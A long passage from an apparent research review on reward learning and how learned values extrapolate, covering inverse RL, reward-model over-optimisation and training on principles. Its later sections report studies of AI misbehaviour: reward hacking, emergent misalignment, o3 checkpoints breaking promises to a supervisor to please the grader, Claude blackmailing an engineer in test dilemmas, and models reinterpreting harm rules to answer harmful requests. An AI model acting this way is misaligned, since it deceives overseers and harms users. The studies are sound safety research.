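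Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the true reward also depends on actions. On a standard running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. People often care how an agent reaches an outcome, and a state-only reward can express this only if the designer includes that information in the state.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the restriction and let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. They proved that, for the standard models of an expert, any change in the dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee of transfer. Whatever behaviour the algorithm observes, there are two rewards that both fit it but rank policies in the new environment as differently as possible. The same holds for a change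 of discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect.

Their example is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of those three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Suppose also that both give the opposite values for the mirror-image moves to the left, and 0 for moving straight up or down. The two rewards are then equivalent on the slippery grid. Once the floor is dry, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left.

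These are worst cases, and the second reward is rather contrived. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards might never choose it, and Skalse and Abate discuss how such a preference could be built into the analysis. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for rewards that are limited in size and depend only on the state and action. Under these restrictions, a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to environments with sufficiently similar dynamics. The two results are compatible because they allow different rewards.

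### Watching the expert in more than one environment

If the cart's expert had demonstrated the task with both track layouts, it would have pulled left in one and right in the other, and a reward for pulling left would no longer fit its behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, or two different discount factors, can determine an entropy-regularised expert's reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a computable test for this condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They build a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors, and the reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In a gridworld with 100 states, two experts who faced different amounts of random movement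 were enough to identify the reward.

Rolland and colleagues proved that some rewards can't be identified, however many experts one watches, if the environment has an exogenous variable, meaning one the agent can't influence, such as the weather. An expert who loves sunshine and one who hates it will behave identically if neither can do anything about it. The missing information may be harmless. In a grid with changing winds, watching four experts didn't identify the reward, but the rewards that fitted their behaviour gave optimal behaviour under any other distribution of winds.

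That guarantee holds only while the variable stays exogenous. If an agent gains the ability to change the weather, the reward splinters, because the agent has to choose between sunshine and rain and the demonstrations contain no evidence about which one people want.

Checking the rank is also not enough with limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed two environments that pass the test, although the expert's actions have almost no effect in either. The exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, and it does very badly in a third environment where actions matter. They therefore measure how different the environments are. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone form a subspace, and both subspaces contain the constant shifts. Let θ₂ be the smallest angle between the subspaces after setting aside that shared direction.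 If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then its loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants of the problem. Tests in a windy grid agreed. Rewards learned from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind transferred better to a south wind when the winds were stronger. But for entropy-regularised experts the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. A useful guarantee over long tasks would need an extremely good fit to the experts.

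In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where to watch the expert. It estimates how much each available environment would reveal about the parts of the reward it is still uncertain about, and asks for a demonstration in the most informative one. In the main experiment, it had 100 demonstrations, spread over up to ten small random environments. The table gives the loss compared with the best policy, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. In the first column, the training environments differed from each other about equally, and in the second, some differed far more than others.

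| What the learner did | Equal differences | Unequal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose environments actively, learned a reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycled through all ten, learned a reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Imitated experts from several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Stayed in one environment, learned a reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Stayed in one environment, copied the behaviour | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With only one training environment, copying the expert worked better than learning a reward and replanning. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore depends on training in environments varied enough to get the reward right.

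In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A designer choosing demonstrations by hand would probably have discarded these mazes, but an expert that can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary squares.

All these methods assume a known relation between the expert's reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour without such assumptions. The last two analyses allow small departures from this relation, adding an error that depends on how suboptimal the expert is.

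### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want for what they lead to. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes vegetables or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. If her reason is health, an assistant that mistakes this instrumental goal for a terminal one will serve her well until someone invents a healthy ice cream. It will then keep cooking vegetables, because it wrongly learned that she likes them, rather than that she chose them as the healthier option.

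In reinforcement learning, the reward r(s) of a state expresses terminal goals, and its value V(s) also counts the rewards that it is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates them if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) r + βV, with β between 0 and 1 and above 0.

A small β can be disastrous even if the environment stays the same. Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1, reaches a terminal goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the instrumental state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and yields 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose a proxy assigns a reward of 5 to the instrumental state and is correct everywhere else. Under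 the proxy, cycling yields 105 per cycle, or 1.05 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Potential shaping wouldn't cause this, because it rewards the agent for entering a promising state and penalizes it for leaving, so the agent can't gain by staying. With conflation, the agent receives the reward again for every step it spends there.

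Common methods of reward learning tend to conflate reward, r, with value, V. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the method treats the preferred clip as the one with more reward in it. But people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge clips this way and compare single steps, the standard method learns V in place of r, up to a constant. They point to an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

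One remedy is to model what people are doing. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), the score of a clip is the reward within it plus the value of its last state,

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),

and the algorithm learns r and V as separate functions. When circumstances change, the agent can keep r and recompute V. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and their example shows how little conflation it takes to cause harm.

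### Changing the reward and keeping the features

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to keep the reward fixed while the dynamics change. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016, do the reverse. They assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′), where φ lists the features and w their weights. For each policy π, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect:

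ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

where φ_t is the feature vector at step t after taking action a in state s. The expected total reward is then w · ψ^π(s, a), for any w.

Suppose the robot that sorts rubes and bleggs has two policies. From its current state, the first would collect 8 red objects and 2 furred ones, and the second 3 red and 9 furred. If red objects are worth 1 each and furred ones nothing, the first policy scores 8 and the second 3. If the weights change to −1 and 1, the scores become −6 and 6, and the robot can switch to the second policy with no further training. It can also choose, at each step, the action with the highest estimated value under any of its old policies. When the estimates are exact, this does at least as well as the best of those policies.

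This would be useful to an agent with several candidate rewards, since it could evaluate its policies under all of them with little computation. But ψ depends on the dynamics, so the agent has to relearn it when they change. The features also have to be the right ones, and the agent can't assume that after splintering. No choice of weights on "red" and "furred" expresses a reward for palladium. The robot can add palladium as a feature, but it has no ψ for that feature and no evidence about its weight. An existing feature can also fail. If "red" is the output of a classifier trained only on red cubes, the classifier may have learned to detect cubes.

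### New dynamics are easier than new concepts

In Armstrong's formalism, the theorems about inverse reinforcement learning mostly deal with cases where a model's probability distribution changes but its features don't. The states, the actions and their rewards are the same in every environment. Common and important examples are a blocked road, a damaged leg and a change in the wind.

CoinRun falls outside these conditions. "Get the coin" and "go right" can both be rewards that depend only on the state, so AIRL's restriction doesn't exclude either. The theorem of Fu and colleagues compares rewards on states that the training dynamics link together, and no training level has a coin in the middle. Adding levels with different gravity or faster monsters doesn't help, because the coin is still at the end in all of them. The general reason is that changing the reward on transitions that are impossible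 in training doesn't affect training behaviour, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains.

Villin and colleagues' bound on their learner's loss in a new environment has a separate term for this kind of ignorance. One term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions of the reward that no training environment could reveal, and more data doesn't reduce it. In their experiments each state has its own feature, so a state that was unreachable in training contributes only to the second term. For larger problems, they suggest using features from a neural network's last hidden layer. The reward could then extend to new states, but how it did so would depend on what the network happened to learn.

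Van Roy raises the related difficulty that a person may judge outcomes in terms of mental states that differ from the states in the designer's model. The algorithm then has to learn what those mental states are as well as how much each is worth.

Watching people in several environments may at least reveal that a feature is missing. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that either the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, or no reward fits both. If doctors in 1900 and in 2000 treated patients with stopped hearts differently, and no single reward over the old features explained both, an agent would have reason to suspect a missing feature. But a poor model of how doctors make decisions could produce the same misfit, and even if a feature were missing, the agent would have to learn what it was from something other than the demonstrations.

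## How well do language models carry learned preferences to new cases?

Text may supply a feature that demonstrations lack. Before a language model learns preferences, it learns to predict an enormous amount of writing in which people discuss death, health, honesty and most other things they care about. If this pretraining gives the model the concept its designers have in mind, a few examples might be enough to pick that concept out. The model could then apply it to cases the examples didn't cover.

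Whether language models carry learned preferences to new cases depends partly on how developers teach those preferences. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons, and optimising against a reward model creates its own distribution shift.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People see two responses to the same prompt x and choose the one they prefer. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the other y⁻. A reward model gives each response a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

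P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change them.

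The comparisons used to train a reward model don't determine what its score measures. If people prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers are usually long, a reward for length fits the comparisons nearly as well as a reward for thoroughness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example of a feature a reward model may learn to use.

When developers train the language model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀, and maximise

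E_π[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The best policy for this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ).

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 2 points. With λ = 0.5, the error makes that response e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to the others as it should be. With λ = 0.25, the factor is about 3,000. A response that the original model almost never gave can therefore become common after training. If the comparisons came from the original model's responses, people will have judged few like it, so the comparisons are unlikely to have corrected its score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) showed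 that the resulting shortfall in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's errors and with 1/λ.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a proxy reward model. Asking people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained the proxies on the gold model's labels and tracked the gold score during optimisation. The gold score rose at first but eventually fell while the proxy score was still improving, which they called over-optimisation.

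With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than the one it started from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

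More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget doesn't raise this limit.

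One experiment measured how gold-model scores depend on M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, the response with the highest proxy score was selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold score reached this way rose roughly in proportion to √log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

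The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Trained reward models can generalise from one response to another, but their results followed the same form. Each further gain still required far more data, at least when a gold model replaced people.

### Tests on unfamiliar preferences

Comparisons held out from the same dataset can't show how a reward model will handle a new kind of case. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) introduced GENIES, a testbed in which researchers train a model on one kind of data and test it on another. The shifts include those from easy questions to hard ones, from short answers to long ones, and from history textbooks to historical fiction. None of the methods tested consistently beat the others. On the shift from short to long answers, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.00 on the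 testbed's measure of transfer and a method called MMS scored 0.63, though a random baseline scored 0.52. On a shift to questions that invite common misconceptions, fine-tuning scored 0.25 and MMS scored 0.15.

Most later benchmarks test finished reward models, which makes the shift from their training data harder to control. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In all but the last category, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

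*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models account for people wanting different things from the same question. Each item has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a version of the prompt that makes it the right choice. For a question about armed robbery, one version requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for a workshop with teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response out of four only 49.27% of the time. The top model on RewardBench 2 ranked 68% of pairs correctly, where guessing gets 50%.

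A reward model that had learned one general standard of quality would struggle on RMGAP, because the test requires it to prefer a response for one prompt and reject the same response for another. Some reward models seem to rely on superficial patterns instead. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that this made a standard Bradley–Terry model perform very badly on a test of known biases.

Benchmark scores also predict the results of training imperfectly, so a developer can't just pick the reward model with the highest score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse language models after training. Scores on RewardBench 2 are more informative, but Malik and colleagues found that training results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

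### Do ensembles and uncertainty estimates help?

Several reward models might correct one another's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising against one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data, because the data left the reward underspecified. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some of their errors.

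A simple calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose each of n reward models misjudges a response by a random amount with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the models' errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the error variance to a tenth of v, the variance for a single model. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the variance only to 0.64v, and no number of models can bring it below 0.6v. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a related result for language models, that if the errors are unbiased, optimising against the average of more and more reward models approaches the result of optimising against the true reward. Reward hacking persists when the models share errors.

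Disagreement among reward models can also serve as an estimate of uncertainty. Developers can subtract a multiple of it from the score, so that the language model gets less reward for responses on which the reward models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a pessimistic method of this general kind can succeed where training on the plain reward model fails, if the comparisons cover the right responses.

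That condition is least likely to hold in new situations. If every member of the ensemble has learned to prefer long answers, they will all give a long, empty answer a high score, and the penalty for disagreement will be small. The 32 networks that all relied on the handwritten digit in Teney and colleagues' collages would have had the same problem. Disagreement alone will not expose such an error, though choosing better comparisons for people to label might.

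### What pretraining adds

A pretrained network may provide a rough substitute for the measure of simplicity that Armstrong's formalism leaves undefined. Concepts that people often write about should be easier for it to use than concepts with arbitrary exceptions. When a few examples fit both kinds of concept, fine-tuning should usually lead it to use the familiar one.

If so, a capable model should be able to learn the right lesson even from poor labels. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often outperformed the weaker models that had supplied the labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

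Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the benefit carries over to new preference data in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small model on correctly labelled comparisons from one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, used it to label further comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. They tested the larger model on the same dataset and on others in the same category with different prompts, response styles and labelling rules. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the larger model lost compared with one trained on correct labels.

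| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 |
| Encouraging confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 |
| Having the strong model write reasons for the weak model to use in labelling | 8.73 | 8.05 |
| Keeping the network close to its pretrained features | −0.11 | 5.45 |

With plain training, weak labels lowered performance by about one point on the same dataset. The gap was six times as large on the other datasets, but weak labels account for only 1.15 points of that. The other 5.2 points remained when the model learned from correct labels in the original dataset, so better labels for the same cases would not have removed most of the gap.

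The method in the last row penalises differences between the network's last-layer activations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Its success suggests that pretraining supplies features that transfer, and that training on one dataset can damage them. But one model that used this method still scored 2.6 points below its weak teacher on a new dataset.

People also judge easy cases more reliably than hard ones, so developers would like what models learn from easy cases to carry over to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Transfer between levels was limited, and it shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew.

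*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging about difficulty, since training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. But the training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes hurt performance, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Both studies measured problem-solving, so they are indirect evidence about values. Still, the failure across representations is worrying for value extrapolation, because splintering often changes the features that describe a case without making the case harder.

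### When a narrow lesson spreads

A few examples can also pick out the wrong concept. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

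The code alone therefore did not cause the change. Two lessons fit the original training data: "write insecure code" and "be the kind of character who would do that to a user". The models seem to have learned something like the broader one. This supports the view that pretraining supplies concepts that a little data can select, but here the data selected a concept that a product's designers would not want.

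*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a possible mechanism in a small set of directions in the model's activations, which existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7%. Removing those directions from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate to zero, while adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased misalignment.

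Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies a lot between questions, and that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the later answers would be. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

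*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect is robust across model families and sizes, but that its cause is still disputed. Scores can also shift substantially when a different judge grades the same outputs, and the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Developers may also wrongly think they have fixed the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on common remedies, such as diluting the bad data or training on harmless data afterwards. After these remedies, the misalignment did not show up in general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data.

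### Developers' wishes and the grader's

Reward-seeking is another unintended behavior that a language model may learn from training. A model trained on text about AI training may be able to represent both what its developers want and what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They generated synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets. In one set, the grader G rewards some feature f of the output and another party D, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If R is the rate at which f then appears in the model's work, the measure is

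Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe the two preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Most tests used trivial features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. The models' preferences among users, developers and the law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to the documents.

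In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then choose between breaking the promise and failing to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Δ |
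|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled in its reasoning that leadership would treat a broken promise as a serious failure, then broke the promise because it expected the grader to reward finishing the task. It can't have made that choice because it didn't know what the developers wanted. In another experiment, the method detected a similar change in the open model gpt-oss-120b after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. The model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

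Most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from one run, although van der Weij and colleagues' framework might help predict when it will recur. The method also gave some wrong answers when Højmark and colleagues validated it. In three of four evaluations, it measured a slight preference for the grader in a model they had trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not fully worked. The change between checkpoints is more reliable than any single score, because any bias in the documents would have been the same at each checkpoint.

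### Training on principles and their reasons

Written principles could specify which of several concepts a model's examples are meant to teach. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document of such principles, called a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules for choosing between responses, while the current one gives arguments for every value and rule. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) built a constitution from reasons and values stated by members of the public, and survey participants overwhelmingly preferred it to one produced by an earlier method.

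In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether a model generalises better when its training examples include reasons. Their evaluations put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

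Another training set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on this set used one twenty-eighth as much text as the best set of similar dilemmas and produced the same improvement, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of alignment. This experiment is closer to value extrapolation than most tests of reward models, because the training cases differed from the test cases in who faced the dilemma and what the model had to do. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

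Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures arose because safety training was mostly chat, with no examples of Claude using tools on its own. In unfamiliar settings, Claude relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, some of it from science fiction. In one of their tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material did not focus on blackmail.

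Later training can weaken learned preferences. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking some of them. One experiment rewarded answering harmful requests, and another rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The models learned both behaviours, though they were slower than the original model to start answering harmful requests. Some benefits survived, including less cheating than the original model on tasks unlike the coding environments.

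Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with the results for Claude. But the reasons were not very good. One version of the constitution gave none, another said that the rules applied because they were in the constitution, and a third derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. The experiment also tested whether the rules held up when the model was rewarded for breaking them, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour extended to new situations.

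After the training that rewarded harmful answers, when the constitution-trained models gave a harmful answer, they first argued that their rules did not cover the request 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The constitution-trained models still referred to the rule against serious harm, but they had learned to interpret "serious harm" so narrowly that the rule rarely applied.

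## When should an agent ask, and what can the answers settle?

The constitution-trained models decided for themselves what counted as "serious harm", when they could have asked a person. But people have time to answer only a limited number of questions, and an agent can easily waste them on comparisons whose answers it could have predicted. In active reward learning, the agent estimates how much it would learn from each possible question before asking any.

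### What a question is worth

The agent starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward r a probability P(r). For every question q that it could ask, it computes the expected information gain,

IG(q) = H(a | q) − Σ_r P(r) H(a | q, r),

where a is the person's answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the reward, since people don't always answer consistently. The agent asks the question with the highest gain, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule,

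P(r | a) ∝ P(a | q, r) P(r),

and starts again. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this loop to demonstrations. In its example, an agent is unsure how good or bad mud, water and lava are, and it chooses the starting square from which an expert's route would reveal the most.

Suppose a CoinRun agent gives "get the coin" and "go right" a probability of ½ each. It shows a person two runs of an ordinary training level, one that ends at the coin and one in which a monster kills the character halfway, and asks which is better. Both candidates predict the same answer, so the gain is 0 bits. It then asks about two runs of a level with the coin halfway along. In one the character takes the coin, and in the other it jumps over the coin and carries on to the right-hand end. The candidates predict opposite answers, so H(a | q) is 1 bit. The second term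 is 0, so the gain is 1 bit, which is enough to eliminate one candidate.

If the person picks the wrong run 5% of the time, the question about the moved coin yields 0.71 bits, and the answer raises the probability of one candidate from 50% to 95%. The second term in the formula also stops the agent from asking questions just because their answers are hard to predict. If two runs reached the same coin equally quickly, the person would choose between them at random, so the agent couldn't predict the choice and would learn nothing about the reward from it. A question with two possible answers can yield at most 1 bit, and some older selection rules can choose questions that yield much less. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that one of these rules can select a comparison between a run and itself.

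All of this depends on the prior. Suppose the person really wants the character to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, but the agent's prior gives that reward zero probability. When the agent asks about the moved coin, the person prefers the run that continues to the end, where the wall is, so the agent becomes certain of "go right". Every further question now appears to be worth 0 bits, including a question about a level with the wall in the middle, which would expose the mistake. Even if the person volunteers the answer to that question, Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of the wall reward, because it multiplies by a prior of zero.

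Allowing for human error doesn't help. In a level with the wall halfway and the coin at the far end, the person prefers the run that stops at the wall. Both of the agent's candidate rewards give that answer a 5% chance, so their probabilities don't change, and the agent in effect treats the answer as a slip. If the third reward had started with a probability of one in 1,000, three such answers would have raised it to 87%. But the agent might never have asked, because it would have expected only 0.004 bits of information from the first question.

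### Asking where reward models disagree

Researchers often train several reward models and ask people about the cases on which the models disagree, because a neural network doesn't come with a list of candidate rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, without showing the agent the true reward. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and chose the better clip. The researchers normally trained three reward models on the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

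With 700 answers per task, Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers collected in under an hour. But the choice of questions explains only part of this success. Choosing by disagreement, which they called a crude approximation, led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing at random.

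The timing of the questions mattered too. When the researchers asked all the questions at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached states that nobody had judged. In the tennis-like game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long volleys.

One weakness of counting disagreements is that it ignores how confident the reward models are. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the usual formula for disagreement, p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of reward models that prefer the first clip. By this formula, two models that give the first clip a 51% and a 49% chance of being preferred disagree as much as two that give it 95% and 5%. The expected information gain is 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.71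 bits in the second.

But a better formula for choosing questions may not be enough. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) used simulated answers to test seven explanations for the mixed results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, none of four selection rules, including information gain, beat random choice. Choosing questions one at a time worked better than choosing ten at once, since ten individually informative questions may all provide the same information. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each round also helped, but it helped random selection as well.

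The most likely explanation was that CartPole is too easy. About 30 answers were enough to learn the task, and a network trained on so few examples estimates its uncertainty badly. Clarke then tried a small grid containing a goal and a square of lava. About 95% of the clips from an agent moving at random contained no reward, so the reward model usually learned very little from a random pair. Active selection did beat random choice here, though Clarke averaged over only three runs.

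Clarke concluded that active selection should help when a task requires many answers and the agent produces informative behaviour often enough for the pairs considered to include some of it. An agent that only plays ordinary CoinRun levels does not meet the second condition, no matter how it chooses its questions.

### Learning from second-best choices

People can also compare reward functions by looking at the behaviour each one produces. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Alice, who is designing a reward for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this process, so she forgets to penalise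 them, and it later buys one.

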